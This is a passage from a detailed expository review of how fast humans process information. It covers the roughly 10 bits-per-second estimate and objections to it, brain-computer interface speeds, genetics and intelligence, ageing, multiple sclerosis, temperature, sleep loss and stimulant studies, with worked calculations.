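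Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, question whether people process information at a constant rate. They note that earlier evidence for a constant rate came from simple tasks with separate choices, and they studied continuous tracking instead. In their analysis, following the predictable part of a target's movement takes almost no processing, so only the response to surprises counts as processing in real time. The information rate of that response rose as the task became harder. People may therefore often work below their maximum because a task doesn't demand more or because the extra effort isn't worth it, in which case a low rate on an easy task would not show their limit.

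### Unconscious control of movement

The most important objection to the estimate of 10 bits per second is that it omits most of what the nervous system does to control the body. In a comment that Xie and Alanwar summarise, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski (2025) argue that unconscious control of movement engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and accounts for most of a person's information throughput. Sauerbrei told The New York Times that the rate would be vastly higher if it included signals such as those for standing, walking and recovering from a stumble.

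Zheng and Meister's own definition supports this objection. For someone crossing loose stones, every correction that prevents a fall matters to the task of staying upright, so it should count in the same way as a keystroke. Their table contains no task of this kind. The closest is the aiming experiment, in which people moved their forearms back and forth between small targets. The usual measure there depends only on the distance to the target, D, and its width, W:

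information per movement = log₂(2D/W)

Hitting a target that is 16 centimetres away and 1 centimetre wide conveys 5 bits, so two such movements per second convey 10 bits per second. The measure ignores the adjustments that the shoulder, back and legs make to keep the person steady while the arm moves.

It is hard to say how much higher the total would be. Paradromics, a company that develops brain implants, estimates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second. The calculation gives each of 14 groups of joints ten possible positions, recorded ten times per second, and assumes that every position is equally likely and unrelated to the one before. Real joints move smoothly and together, which lowers the figure, but measuring their positions more finely would raise it. A description of posture also includes variation that makes no difference to any task. The estimate is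 best read as a sign that the body could express far more than 10 bits per second, which is how Paradromics uses it.

Zheng and Meister consider one kind of unconscious processing, the effect of visual experience on a developing brain. In one experiment, kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. If their brains had fully adapted to seeing lines within a 40-degree range of orientations instead of 180, they would have learned log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This suggests that the general statistics of a scene add little information to the brain's wiring. But Sauerbrei and Pruszynski's objection concerns the signals that control movement from moment to moment, which this estimate does not cover.

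However, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski accept that the limit appears to hold for deliberate cognition, and Sauerbrei called the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight". Someone who talks while walking over rough ground handles more information than the words alone would suggest, but the extra bits keep the person upright and do not help them reason faster. If anything, they strengthen the case that the limit is not caused by a shortage of signalling capacity, because the same kind of tissue handles much more information when the work does not have to pass through one deliberate choice after another.

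### Would a brain–computer interface help?

If the mind were much faster than speech and fingers, a direct connection to the brain would speed up communication. Elon Musk has described this as the purpose of Neuralink, his brain-implant company, because he considers communication through the fingers too slow. Zheng and Meister predict that his brain would still communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, so he could just as well use a telephone. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who took no part in their work, told Scientific American that perhaps no amount of neural engineering could get around the limit, though he added that nobody really knows why it exists.

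So far, brain-computer interfaces have been slower than healthy hands and voices. Zheng and Meister cite a device with electrodes in the brain that decoded intended handwriting at 90 characters per minute in 2021, and another that decoded intended speech at up to 62 words per minute in 2023. At 1 bit per character, those speeds are 1.5 and about 5 bits per second, without subtracting for errors.

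Devices without implants are slower still. *What limits the performance of current invasive brain machine interfaces?*, from 2014, put EEG-based interfaces at less than 0.5 bits per second. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, from 2026, found that people using the non-implanted Brainfingers interface in a pointing test were no faster than that.

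| Means of communication | Approximate bits/s |
|---|---|
| Brainfingers, pointing (2026) | 0.3–0.5 |
| EEG interfaces (2014) | Under 0.5 |
| Implant that decodes handwriting (2021) | 1.5 |
| Average typing | 4 |
| Implant that decodes speech (2023) | Up to 5 |
| Computer mouse, pointing (2026) | 4.8–6.4 |
| Advanced typing | 10 |
| Speech at a comfortable pace | 13 |

Rates for pointing and for text rest on different assumptions, so small differences in the table mean little. For a person who can neither speak nor type, even 5 bits per second is a large gain. A healthy person would need a device more than twice as fast as the 2023 speech implant to match the speed of their own speech. An average typist might triple their speed with such a device, but they could do the same by dictating.

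Faster devices would not necessarily let people express more. Jiang argues that software can decode brain states that the user would not confirm as their own expression. A word can become active in the brain's language system while it is only one of several candidates. A person may also prepare an action and then cancel it, read silently, or suppress a remark. An interface that sent out everything it could decode would send some things the person never meant to say.

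Software can still save the user some work by predicting what they want to say. Suppose it proposes a 20-word sentence. The user needs about 5 seconds to read it at 238 words per minute and another half second to accept it, compared with 7.5 seconds to say it aloud at 160 words per minute. Communication becomes about 1.4 times as fast if every proposal is right. If half are wrong and the user has to speak those sentences instead, the average time per sentence rises to more than 9 seconds, which is slower than talking. Shorter proposals or more reliable predictions would improve the result, but as long as users check the text sent in their name, their reading speed limits the gain.

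The brain could still carry a faster stream of plans or meanings that ordinary behaviour never reveals. The cube and card records make a very fast intake of new information less likely, since competitors who only had to look and memorise reached just 12 to 18 bits per second. But those records measure only what a person can later recall and use, so a rapid stream of thoughts that vanished at once would not show up in them.

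Jiang doubts that such a stream could run hundreds of times faster than behaviour, because the brain evolved to control a body. He points out that mammals' brains vary several thousandfold in volume, yet their rhythms of activity have similar frequencies. One proposed explanation is that muscles work at about the same speed in all mammals, and the brain has to match their timing. This evolutionary argument makes a vastly faster inner stream seem unlikely, but it isn't a measurement. To detect such a stream, researchers would have to decode a person's choices faster than the person could express them, then show that the person had made those choices and not just considered them.

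## Genes, intelligence and mental speed

Some people respond faster than others on almost every simple task, and they also tend to score higher on intelligence tests. There is only weak evidence that these people have faster nerves, or that faster nerves make them more intelligent.

### How much healthy adults differ

In *Is General Intelligence Little More Than the Speed of Higher-Order Processing?*, Schubert, Hagemann and Frischkorn (2017) measured response times in 122 people aged 18 to 60 with no history of mental illness. In one task, a cross appeared in one of up to four squares on a screen and the participant pressed the matching key. Another was a version of Sternberg's memory task. The table gives results from the first session.

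| Task | Mean response time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Cross, one possible square | 316 ms | 53 ms |
| Cross, two possible squares | 383 ms | 58 ms |
| Cross, four possible squares | 477 ms | 83 ms |
| Memory task, one digit | 591 ms | 116 ms |
| Memory task, five digits | 890 ms | 241 ms |

People's times varied more on harder tasks, with a standard deviation of 15% of the mean for two squares and 27% for five digits. Each extra digit added about 75 milliseconds, twice as much as for Sternberg's eight students, so his figure may be too low for adults in general.

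Some of this spread comes from age. If age accounted for a fifth of the variance (the square of the standard deviation), people of the same age would still have a standard deviation of about 52 milliseconds in the two-square task. If their times were roughly normally distributed around the same mean, the middle 80% would take between 316 and 450 milliseconds. Someone at the slow end of that range would take about 1.4 times as long as someone at the fast end.

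The differences are fairly stable. Schubert and colleagues repeated the tasks about eight months later and found that a general speed, common to all the tasks and both sessions, accounted for 53% to 76% of the variance in each measure. Most of the rest was specific to a task, so a person can be quick at one kind of decision and average at another.

### What twins show about genes

Twin studies compare identical twins, who share practically all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. In *Visual search*, a study of about 300 twin pairs, people looked for a target on a screen. When the target was there, they took 2.6 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.74 seconds. The correlation between twins' times was 0.41 for identical pairs and 0.19 for fraternal pairs.

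If genes make identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, doubling the difference between the two correlations gives a rough estimate of the genetic share. Here that was 44%. The estimate from the fitted model was 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 54%. The other 60% came from experiences that twins do not share and from measurement error. Growing up in the same home seemed to matter little, although the study was too small to rule out a sizeable effect.

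Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a particular population that genetic differences account for. A heritability of 40% does not mean that genes produce 40% of any one person's response time, or that the person cannot become faster. If practice made everyone 50 milliseconds faster, the average response time would fall, but the heritability could stay the same.

### The search for individual genes

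Genome-wide studies look for places in the genome where common DNA variants are associated with a trait. Davies, Lam and colleagues (2018), in *Study of 300,486 individuals identifies 148 independent genetic loci*, analysed the reaction times of 330,069 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Participants saw two cards at a time and pressed a button as quickly as possible if the symbols matched.

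Davies and colleagues found 42 locations in the genome, or loci, linked to reaction time, 40 of them new. All the common variants together accounted for 7.4% of the variance in reaction time. This is far below the twin estimate, partly because the test was short. Each person's score came from only four trials, compared with 40 in other large British surveys, and the scores of people who took the test twice correlated at only 0.55. Random error adds to the total variance but not to the genetic part of it. If 45% of the variance was error, common variants would account for about 13% of the remainder.

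Rare variants, which these methods largely miss, may explain some of the remaining gap. Davies and colleagues also point out that their method tends to underestimate heritability. Heritability estimates for general cognitive function, the ability that different mental tests have in common, are 20% to 30% from common variants and about 50% from family-based studies that also capture rarer variants.

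The genetic correlation between reaction time and general cognitive function was 0.25. This is a modest overlap, since 0 would mean the genetic influences on the two traits were unrelated and 1 would mean they matched completely. Of the 11,600 variants linked to general cognitive function, 71% had a consistent direction of effect on reaction time. But among the 160 variants clearly linked to both traits, only 82 did, about as many as expected by chance. Those 160 variants lie in six loci, so they provide much less evidence than 160 independent variants would.

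A polygenic score adds up the small effects of a person's genetic variants. In independent samples, the score for reaction time explained very little of the variance in general cognitive function, at most 0.56%. No biological category of genes stood out for reaction time, so the results offer no particular support for the idea that quick people have genes for faster axons.

A later and larger UK Biobank study, *Genome-wide association study in 404,302 individuals identifies 7 significant loci* (Wootton, Shadrin and colleagues, 2023), examined how much a person's reaction time varies from trial to trial, rather than their average reaction time. Common variants accounted for 3% of the variance in this trait, compared with the 28% to 50% that twin and family studies attribute to genes. None of the seven loci reached significance in a second sample of about 45,000 people, which was much smaller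 and included several ancestry groups. Researchers still use the 2018 results for average reaction time, as in *Exploring cerebrospinal fluid metabolites, cognitive function, and brain atrophy* (2025).

### Do faster nerves make people more intelligent?

In the early 1990s, some researchers thought they had found a direct link between conduction velocity and intelligence. Reed and Jensen (1992) timed the brain's response to a visual stimulus in male students and divided the length of each student's head by the delay. Students with higher values, and so apparently faster signals between the eye and the visual cortex, scored higher on a reasoning test. Rijsdijk and Boomsma (1997) reported a weak correlation between IQ and conduction velocity in the arm among young Dutch twins, and attributed the correlation to genes that affect both.

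But the same Dutch twins had shown no such correlation about two years earlier, when they took a different intelligence test. Wickett and Vernon (1994) could not reproduce an earlier positive finding for nerves in the arm. Reed and Jensen themselves found a link for the visual pathway but not for the arm.

The visual measure does not isolate conduction velocity, because the delay includes processing time in the retina and at several synapses. It also divides head length by the delay, so people with longer heads get a higher value for the same delay. People with larger brains score slightly higher on intelligence tests on average, so head size could produce part of the correlation even if everyone's axons were equally fast.

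Researchers are still studying this open question. *The nerve conduction variables in relation to academic performance* (2026) compares nerve measurements with the academic results of male medical students, but notes that testing nerves outside the brain does not directly measure processing inside it.

In any case, conduction velocity could explain only a small part of the differences in response time, unless it also affected how long the decision itself took. In the earlier example of a 640-millisecond decision, signals spent 50 milliseconds travelling along axons. If people's conduction velocities had a standard deviation of 10%, travel times would have a standard deviation of about 5 milliseconds. The standard deviation of response times in the two-square task was 58 milliseconds, so differences in travel time would account for less than 1% of the variance.

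### Response times, brain responses and intelligence

Response times are more reliably linked to intelligence than nerve measurements are. Schubert and colleagues cite earlier correlations of 0.22 to 0.45 in size for tasks like theirs. Der and Deary (2017) found that the relationship also varies with age when they tested 2,196 Scottish people in three groups, aged about 30, 50 and 69 (*The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age*). Because the people in each group were close in age, the slowing that comes with age did not distort the correlation within the group.

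To find out which part of the response is faster in more intelligent people, Schubert and colleagues recorded EEG while participants did the response-time tasks. In a separate session, the participants took a test of abstract reasoning and did 45 other intelligence tasks. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how general intelligence relates to three kinds of speed.

| Measure | Correlation with general intelligence | Variance in common |
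|---|---|---|
| Speed of pressing the key | 0.43 | 18% |
| Delay of early brain responses, at about 90 to 140 ms | 0.33 | 11% |
| Delay of later brain responses, at about 210 to 415 ms | −0.89 | 79% |

With a correlation of 0.43, someone whose mental speed is one standard deviation above average has an expected IQ about 6 points above average. Many people can still be slow but score high, or the reverse.

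The later brain responses, which reflect evaluating a stimulus, updating memory and selecting an action, came sooner in more intelligent people. The early responses, which reflect sensory processing, came slightly later. This counts against Reed and Jensen's explanation, since their measure depended on an early visual response, and against any theory in which a property of the whole brain, such as better myelin everywhere, makes intelligent people faster at every stage. However, the timing of the early responses was hard to measure consistently, and stable differences between people accounted for only 11% to 14% of its variance.

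Studies that estimate drift rate, the speed at which evidence builds up towards a choice, also link intelligence to the speed of deciding rather than of perceiving or moving. *Neurocognitive Psychometrics of Intelligence* (Schubert and Frischkorn, 2020) reports that several studies found correlations of 0.60 to 0.90 between drift rate and intelligence. Non-decision time, which includes the time signals take to travel along sensory and motor nerves, had no consistent relationship with cognitive ability.

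### Why the correlation of 0.89 is so high

Earlier studies usually found weak and inconsistent correlations between brain-response delays and intelligence. The 0.89 correlation is stronger because it is between latent variables, which are traits that researchers infer from what several measurements have in common. The delay in any one task also depends on the task itself, how the person feels that day and noise in the EEG. These influences have little to do with intelligence, so they weaken the raw correlation.

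In a simple case,

raw correlation = latent correlation × √(a × b)

where a is the share of variance in the first measure that reflects the underlying trait, and b is the same share for the second. Suppose that 20% of the variance in one brain-response delay reflects a person's general speed of higher-order processing, and 70% of the variance in a test score reflects general intelligence. A latent correlation of 0.89 would then give a raw one of only

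0.89 × √(0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.33

Correcting for dilution changes the correlation for key presses much less, because a person's general speed already accounts for most of the variance in each task.

The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of how much a measure reflects the trait. If the share were 30% instead of 20%, the same raw correlation of 0.33 would imply a latent correlation of 0.73. A latent correlation also describes ideal measurements that nobody can make, so a psychologist could not estimate a person's IQ from their EEG nearly as accurately as the latent correlation suggests.

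There are other reasons to treat the correlation of −0.89 with caution. Schubert and colleagues had only 122 participants, and by one of the two standard measures their model fitted the data less well than researchers usually require. A simpler model gave −0.78. The intelligence battery included tests of processing speed, which could have inflated the correlation, but it was still −0.83 when the researchers used only reasoning tests.

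Even a perfect correlation would not show that speed causes intelligence. More intelligent people may be faster because they understand the task better or stay focused on it. Speed can also raise scores because many tests have a time limit. In UK Biobank's reasoning test, for example, the score is the number of questions out of 13 that a person answers correctly in two minutes. If two people reason equally well but one takes 20 seconds per question and the other takes 15, the first gets through six questions and the second gets through eight.

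### The nicotine experiment

To test whether greater mental speed causes higher intelligence, researchers have to change a person's speed and see whether their intelligence test score changes too. Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018), in *Faster, but not smarter*, did this with nicotine patches. The conference abstract, *Faster equals smarter?*, reports that the experiment had 47 participants. Each was tested both with nicotine and with a placebo, and neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which was being given.

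People responded faster in Sternberg's memory task when given nicotine (p = 0.026), and their P3, one of the later brain responses, came sooner (p = 0.010). The P3 was the response most closely tied to intelligence in the 2017 study. But intelligence test scores did not change significantly (p = 0.078). Schubert and colleagues concluded that the results contradict theories in which greater speed causes greater intelligence.

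The experiment is good evidence against a strong version of those theories, but it could easily have missed a small effect. Suppose nicotine increased speed by 0.3 of the standard deviation between people. IQ would rise by about 4 points if the entire correlation of 0.89 were causal, or by about 2 points if the correlation were instead 0.43, the figure for response times. If scores on two sittings of the test correlate at 0.8, an experiment with 47 people would detect a 4-point gain more than 80% of the time but a 2-point gain only about 30% of the time.

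Science Norway's *Nicotine worsens processing ability* describes a Danish experiment with 24 non-smokers in which nicotine made people answer faster but process information less well. If the patches had a similar side effect, it could have cancelled out a benefit from speed. The effect may also differ between people. *Nicotine and Cognition in Cognitively Normal Older Adults* summarises a study in which nicotine helped those who did worst without it and impaired those who did best, so an average effect near zero could reflect gains for some people and losses for others.

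An older experiment, *Smoking and Raven IQ* (Stough, Mangan and colleagues, 1994), had the opposite result. People scored higher on a reasoning test when they had smoked than when they had not. But people know whether they have just smoked, and regular smokers may do worse than usual when they go without. The 2018 experiment is more convincing because it used placebo patches.

Giving adults a drug that works for a few hours also cannot show what faster processing does over years. A child who processes information slightly faster might learn more from each lesson and conversation, and so build up knowledge and methods that later raise test scores. Nicotine acts on chemical signalling at synapses and does not change the thickness or myelin of axons, so the experiment does not directly test the effects of faster conduction.

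### A shared cause in brain structure

Schubert and Frischkorn suggest that mental speed and intelligence are correlated because both depend on how the brain's networks are built. A common cause like this would explain why nicotine could change one without the other. It could also produce a substantial correlation even if neither affected the other. For example, if some feature of the brain correlated at 0.65 with both mental speed and intelligence, the two would correlate at 0.65 × 0.65, or about 0.42.

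White matter is one candidate. Researchers assess it with scans that track how water moves through the tissue, because water moves more easily along axons than across them. The results depend on myelin, axon diameter and how densely and neatly the fibres are packed. *Inferring neurocognition using artificial intelligence on brain MRIs* cites a study in which one of these measures accounted for 10% of the variance in general intelligence, but warns that such findings may not replicate.

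A white matter measure that explains ten per cent of the variance in intelligence has a correlation with it of about 0.32. If the measure were related just as strongly to mental speed, it would produce a correlation of only about 0.10 between speed and intelligence. White matter, at least as scans measure it, is therefore unlikely to fully explain the link between the two.

Grey matter may contribute too. *Diffusion markers of dendritic density and arborization in gray matter* reports higher intelligence in people with larger brains and sparser, well-organised dendrites, and the same pattern in a second sample given a different intelligence test. The paper suggests this arrangement speeds up processing. If so, the gain would come from how the connections are laid out, not necessarily from faster signals along each one.

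Even if speed and intelligence share a cause, speed could also affect intelligence. In several studies that Schubert and Frischkorn cite, processing speed and working memory (the ability to hold and use information briefly) fully accounted for the link between white matter and reasoning ability. In research that followed children and adolescents, white matter predicted changes in speed, which predicted changes in working memory, which in turn predicted the development of reasoning. This fits the idea that speed matters over years of development even if a brief increase does nothing for an adult's test score. But the evidence is still correlational, and response-time tests may pick up differences in brain structure that scans miss. Speed would then appear to affect reasoning when it is only a better measure of those differences than a scan.

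## Age, illness, temperature and drugs

A person's mental speed changes over a lifetime and even within a day. Age, illness, cold, drugs and lack of sleep all affect how quickly people respond, but they act on different parts of the process. For instance, loss of myelin slows signals along axons, while caution delays a response even if the brain works as fast as before.

### Why older people respond more slowly

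People begin to respond more slowly in simple tasks in their twenties. Theisen, Lerche and colleagues (2020) set out the competing explanations in *Age differences in diffusion model parameters*. Signals in an ageing brain may become noisier, which would slow thinking in general. Or older people may see less well, move more slowly or want more evidence before they answer. The drift-diffusion model can help tell these explanations apart.

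Von Krause, Radev and Voss (2022), in *Mental speed is high until age 60*, applied the model to 1,185,882 people aged 10 to 80 who had taken an online test of implicit racial bias. Participants pressed one of two keys to sort words and pictures into categories such as "good" and "bad". The researchers treated the test as 120 simple decisions and ignored what it is meant to reveal about bias. Conventional methods would have been too slow to estimate each person's parameters, given the number of people, so the researchers used neural networks trained on simulated responses.

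The table gives the average difference per year of age for the harder half of the test, in which correct responses averaged 1.00 second.

| Measure | From about 20 to 60 | From the early or mid-sixties to 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | +6 ms | +22 ms |
| Drift rate | About 0 from the age of 24 | −0.020 from the age of 60 |
| Boundary separation (caution) | +0.011 | +0.021 |
| Non-decision time | +2 ms | +2 ms |

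Between the ages of 20 and 60, response times grow by about 240 milliseconds, or roughly a quarter. Greater caution and longer non-decision time are enough to explain this. If drift rate stays at the sample's average of 1.58 and boundary separation, the measure of caution, rises from 1.83 to 2.27, mean decision time increases by 160 milliseconds, from 0.52 to 0.68 seconds. The longer non-decision time adds the other 80. In the same model, the extra caution lowers the error rate from about 5% to just under 3%.

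After 60, drift rate falls too. By 80 it is about 0.4 lower, a drop of a quarter. This slower thinking would by itself add roughly 160 milliseconds to the decision, but response times rise by about 400 milliseconds because caution and non-decision time also increase.

These measures do not all improve together in young people. Drift rate rose until about age 30, but non-decision time was shortest at 14 to 16. Signals between distant brain areas keep getting faster until after 30, so something other than conduction velocity must strongly influence non-decision time.

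### General slowing

The results challenge an influential theory of ageing. Salthouse (1996), in *The Processing-Speed Theory of Adult Age Differences in Cognition*, proposed that many mental operations slow down during adulthood and that this impairs reasoning in two ways. First, a person who takes longer over the early steps of a problem may run out of time for the later ones. Second, even without a deadline, they may forget early results before they can use them, which Salthouse called the simultaneity mechanism. For example, someone adding up a long bill may forget the first subtotal before they have worked out the second.

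Evidence suggests that speed and cognitive ageing are closely linked. *Mediation of Adult Age Differences in Cognition by Reductions in Working Memory* reports three studies with a total of 672 adults aged 20 to 84. Age differences in cognitive performance became much smaller when the analysis controlled for working memory and for how quickly people compared simple items. But scores on such comparisons also depend on caution and movement.

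A stable drift rate between ages 24 and 60 is hard to reconcile with a general slowing that starts in early adulthood. It also counts against brain signals becoming steadily noisier over those years, because the model measures drift relative to noise, and noisier signals would have lowered the drift rate. The fall in drift rate after 60 fits Salthouse's theory better.

The main weakness of the million-person study is that it used only one task, in which drift rate partly reflects how strongly people associate the categories, as well as their general speed. *Do Non-Decision Times Mediate the Association between Age and Intelligence* used a wider range of tasks and found a different pattern. Most tasks showed no simple correlation between age and drift rate, but an exploratory analysis that allowed for curved relationships found that drift rate rose until about 30 and then declined steadily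 until about 60. It is therefore uncertain whether drift rate really plateaus in middle age. In both studies, drift rate peaks later than raw response times suggest.

The study also compared people of different ages at one point in time, so differences between generations could have affected the results. Its participants were volunteers with an average age of 27, and only 169 were 80. Two outside researchers raised further concerns in Medical Xpress (2022): Madden wanted tasks that varied in their demands on perception and attention, and Boustani pointed out that the study could not separate normal ageing from early Alzheimer's disease. If some older participants had undiagnosed dementia, drift rate in healthy people would fall less after 60 than the averages suggest.

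People of the same age differ from one another more than the averages for different ages do. The standard deviation of drift rate in the whole sample was 0.64, larger than the average drop of 0.4 between ages 60 and 80, so many 75-year-olds gather evidence faster than many 30-year-olds.

### Multiple sclerosis and lost myelin

Multiple sclerosis, a disease in which the immune system attacks myelin in the brain and spinal cord, is the closest natural experiment on how losing myelin affects human thinking. Damaged axons conduct more slowly, and some fail to pass signals on at all.

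Doctors can detect the delay with visual evoked potentials, the brain's electrical responses to a visual stimulus such as a checkerboard. In healthy people, a peak called the P100 appears after roughly 100 milliseconds. *Multiple sclerosis reduces synchrony of the magnocellular pathway* compared 16 patients with 16 healthy people using three kinds of image. The P100 appeared after 92 to 95 milliseconds in the healthy group and 133 to 137 in the patients, a delay of around 40 milliseconds.

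*Delayed P100-Like Latencies in Multiple Sclerosis*, which used a different method of analysis, found a smaller delay. The peak came after 187 milliseconds in patients and 161 in controls. Two years later the figures were 196 and 172, so the gap had barely changed. *Longitudinal Analysis of P100 Wave Amplitude and Latency in Multiple Sclerosis* (Ciapă, Donica and colleagues, 2025) followed 15 patients and found that the P100 came about 14 milliseconds later after five years. The disease may not account for all of that increase, since the healthy controls in the two-year study also slowed by 11 milliseconds.

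The P100's timing includes processing in the retina and at synapses, so a 40-millisecond delay can reflect a very large change in the axons. If travel along axons normally took 20 of the first 94 milliseconds, and the whole delay arose there, travel would take three times as long as usual.

Sorrentino, Petkoski and colleagues (2022), in *Whole-Brain Propagation Delays in Multiple Sclerosis, a Combined Tractography-Magnetoencephalography Study*, recorded the magnetic fields that brain activity produces in 18 patients with multiple sclerosis and 20 healthy people at rest. They timed how long a burst of activity in one area took to reach others across the whole brain. Activity spread more slowly in patients, and the slowing was greatest between areas whose connecting fibres had visible damage. But undamaged routes were slower too, perhaps because activity also travels between two areas by indirect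 routes.

Patients also respond more slowly. *Quantitative electroencephalography reveals different physiological profiles between benign and remitting-relapsing multiple sclerosis* gives results from a task with visual cues:

| Group | Mean response time | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | 457 ms | 96% |
| Relapsing-remitting form, with attacks followed by recovery | 516 ms | 89% |
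| "Benign" form, with little physical disability | 551 ms | 81% |

The relapsing-remitting group took 13% longer than the healthy group, and the benign group took 21% longer. If these patients had a visual delay of 40 milliseconds, it would account for about two-thirds of the extra time in the relapsing-remitting group and less than half in the benign group. Slower signals to the hand could account for some of the rest.

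Late signals are probably only part of the explanation, though. If signals only arrived later, people would be slower but just as accurate. *Differential cognitive impairment for diverse forms of multiple sclerosis* found that the P3, a later brain response linked to evaluating a stimulus, was also delayed in patients, and the earlier sensory delay explained only part of this.

*Beyond cognitive slowing* (Forn, Félix-Esbrí and colleagues, 2026) also found a loss of accuracy that slower processing did not explain. The study compared 38 patients with 23 healthy people of similar age and education. On the Symbol Digit Modalities Test, in which people use a key to match as many symbols to digits as they can in a fixed time, patients scored 59 and healthy people 70. Patients were slower on all six computer tasks, by 0.85 to 1.17 standard deviations. They also named fewer pictures correctly, but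 their response times explained very little of the variation in accuracy.

A patient may perform normally when given more time. In *Functional Connectivity at Rest and During Cognitive Processing in Multiple Sclerosis*, ten patients scored 25% lower than seven healthy people on the timed paper version of the symbol test. When each symbol stayed on a screen for two seconds and only accuracy counted, the groups did equally well. The timing of their brain responses did not differ either, but a study this small could easily have missed a real delay.

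### Why multiple sclerosis is an imperfect test

Multiple sclerosis also damages axons and kills neurons, so slow thinking in patients could come from lost tissue instead of lost myelin. Rao, Martin and colleagues (2014), in *Correlations between MRI and Information Processing Speed in MS*, pooled earlier studies of the symbol test. Scores correlated at −0.45 with the volume of visible lesions and at −0.54 with brain shrinkage. Lesions and shrinkage often occur together, so these correlations do not separate their effects. Many of the studies reported only their significant correlations.

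Comparing patients with more and fewer lesions does not solve the problem. *Mapping Brain Lesions to Conduction Delays* (Mazzara, Ziaeemehr and colleagues, 2025) used a computer model to estimate how much each patient's lesions slowed signals. Total lesion volume did not reliably predict the slowing, which suggests that the location of the damage matters more than its total size. The visual delay is not a pure measure of myelin either. *Oculomics analysis in multiple sclerosis* cites research in which patients with longer delays also had less grey and white matter.

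Similar slowing occurs in illnesses that do not primarily attack myelin. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of cognitive impairment in myalgic encephalomyelitis/chronic fatigue syndrome* found that people with chronic fatigue syndrome scored 0.59 standard deviations below healthy people on the symbol test, compared with 0.77 for Forn and colleagues' patients. In *Different decision deficits impair response inhibition in progressive supranuclear palsy*, people with Parkinson's disease gathered evidence more slowly than healthy people (a lower drift rate) but spent less time on perception and movement (a shorter non-decision time).

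Multiple sclerosis is only a rough guide to how much conduction velocity matters. Lost neurons probably slow patients more than delayed signals alone would, while the brain may compensate for some of the damage. Still, the disease can delay the visual response by 40%, yet it lengthened response times by only 13% to 21%. Faster axons would not necessarily speed up a healthy person's responses by a similar amount, because the damage in multiple sclerosis can also block signals or scatter their arrival times.

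### Body temperature

Cooling makes the channels in a neuron's membrane open and close more slowly. Spikes then take longer to develop at each gap in the myelin, so they travel along the nerve more slowly. Cold also slows the chemical steps that release transmitter at a synapse. Doctors usually warm an arm or leg before testing its nerves, because cold can make healthy nerves look diseased.

Biologists describe such effects with a number called Q₁₀, the factor by which a process speeds up when the temperature rises by 10 °C. For a change of ΔT degrees,

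new rate / old rate = Q₁₀^(ΔT/10)

If Q₁₀ is 2, cooling by one degree makes a process take about 7% longer. Conduction typically depends less on temperature than transmitter release does. With illustrative Q₁₀ values of 1.5 for conduction, 3 for the synapse and 2 for the receiving cell, one degree of cooling makes the earlier 28-millisecond step between distant neurons take about 5% longer. Travel time rises from 20 milliseconds to 20.8, the delay at the synapse from 1 to 1.1, and the time in the receiving cell from 7 to 7.5. If every part of a 640-millisecond response slowed by the same proportion, the person would respond about 33 milliseconds later.

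A healthy person's core temperature varies by up to about a degree over the day, so its direct effect on response times should be a few per cent at most. People tend to respond fastest in the late afternoon or early evening, when they are warmest. But the body clock also changes how alert they are, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from temperature.

A person whose core temperature falls by several degrees becomes confused and eventually loses consciousness, so the effects of large changes cannot be predicted by scaling up those of small ones. Fever does not make people think faster, since illness usually slows them down. Cold hands delay the key press even when the brain is at its normal temperature.

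Warmth can stop nerve signals in people with multiple sclerosis. It shortens each spike, so the spike delivers less current to the next gap in the myelin. Healthy axons produce more current than they need, but in a damaged axon the signal may stop. Patients' vision or strength can therefore worsen temporarily after exercise or a hot bath.

### Sleep loss and caffeine

Lack of sleep mainly affects how steadily a person pays attention. Tired people still give many responses at close to their normal speed, but occasionally they take much longer. Suppose a rested person always responds in 250 milliseconds. If, after a sleepless night, 5% of responses take 1.5 seconds and the rest are unchanged, the average rises by 25%, to about 313 milliseconds.

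The effect of a sleepless night depends on the task. It is usually large on long, monotonous tests that require constant attention, and much smaller on the accuracy of reasoning in short tests. An interesting problem can keep a tired person alert for a while. In a job such as driving, a few long pauses matter far more than the average reaction time.

Caffeine acts on the same part of the process. It blocks the brain's receptors for adenosine, a chemical that builds up during waking hours and promotes sleepiness. It does not thicken axons or add myelin. Caffeine typically shortens simple response times by only a few per cent in rested people, while tired people tend to benefit more because they have more alertness to regain. Trials can overstate the benefit because regular coffee drinkers often have to give up caffeine before a test, so part of their improvement may only reverse the effects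 of withdrawal.

### Stimulants and hard problems

Some students and office workers take prescription stimulants hoping to get more done, but the evidence that these drugs speed up thinking in healthy people is weak. *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people* found that methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, improved participants' sense of wellbeing but not their test results, although many already had nearly perfect scores on the attention tests. A meta-analysis cited in *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* found some effect on memory but no significant improvement in attention or executive function, the ability to plan and control one's actions.

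Stimulants can have larger effects in people whose thinking an injury has slowed. *Effects of Methylphenidate on Cognitive Function in Adults with Traumatic Brain Injury* combined five studies and found that methylphenidate shortened choice response times by 0.81 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 1.43). In healthy adults doing Schubert and colleagues' two-square task, a change of that size would be about 47 milliseconds, or 12%. But results varied widely between the studies, and healthy people have less room to improve.

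Most of these tests consist of short, simple tasks. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) gave 40 healthy people aged 18 to 35 a problem that requires planning. Participants saw 10 or 12 items, each with a weight and a value, and had to pack the most valuable combination into a knapsack without exceeding a weight limit. Choosing the items with the most value per unit of weight solves the easiest versions, but in harder ones it leaves spare capacity that a better combination would use.

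Each person came in four times, at least a week apart, and took methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil or a placebo. Neither they nor the experimenters knew which. At every visit they tried eight problems twice, with up to four minutes for each attempt. They found the best combination about half the time, and the drugs did not significantly change that (p = 0.11). But the average value of the knapsacks was slightly lower on the drugs (p = 0.02).

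| Drug | Extra time per problem | Extra moves per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Methylphenidate | 29 s | 6.1 |
| Dextroamphetamine | 19 s | 7.2 |
| Modafinil | 9 s, not significant | 1.9, not significant |

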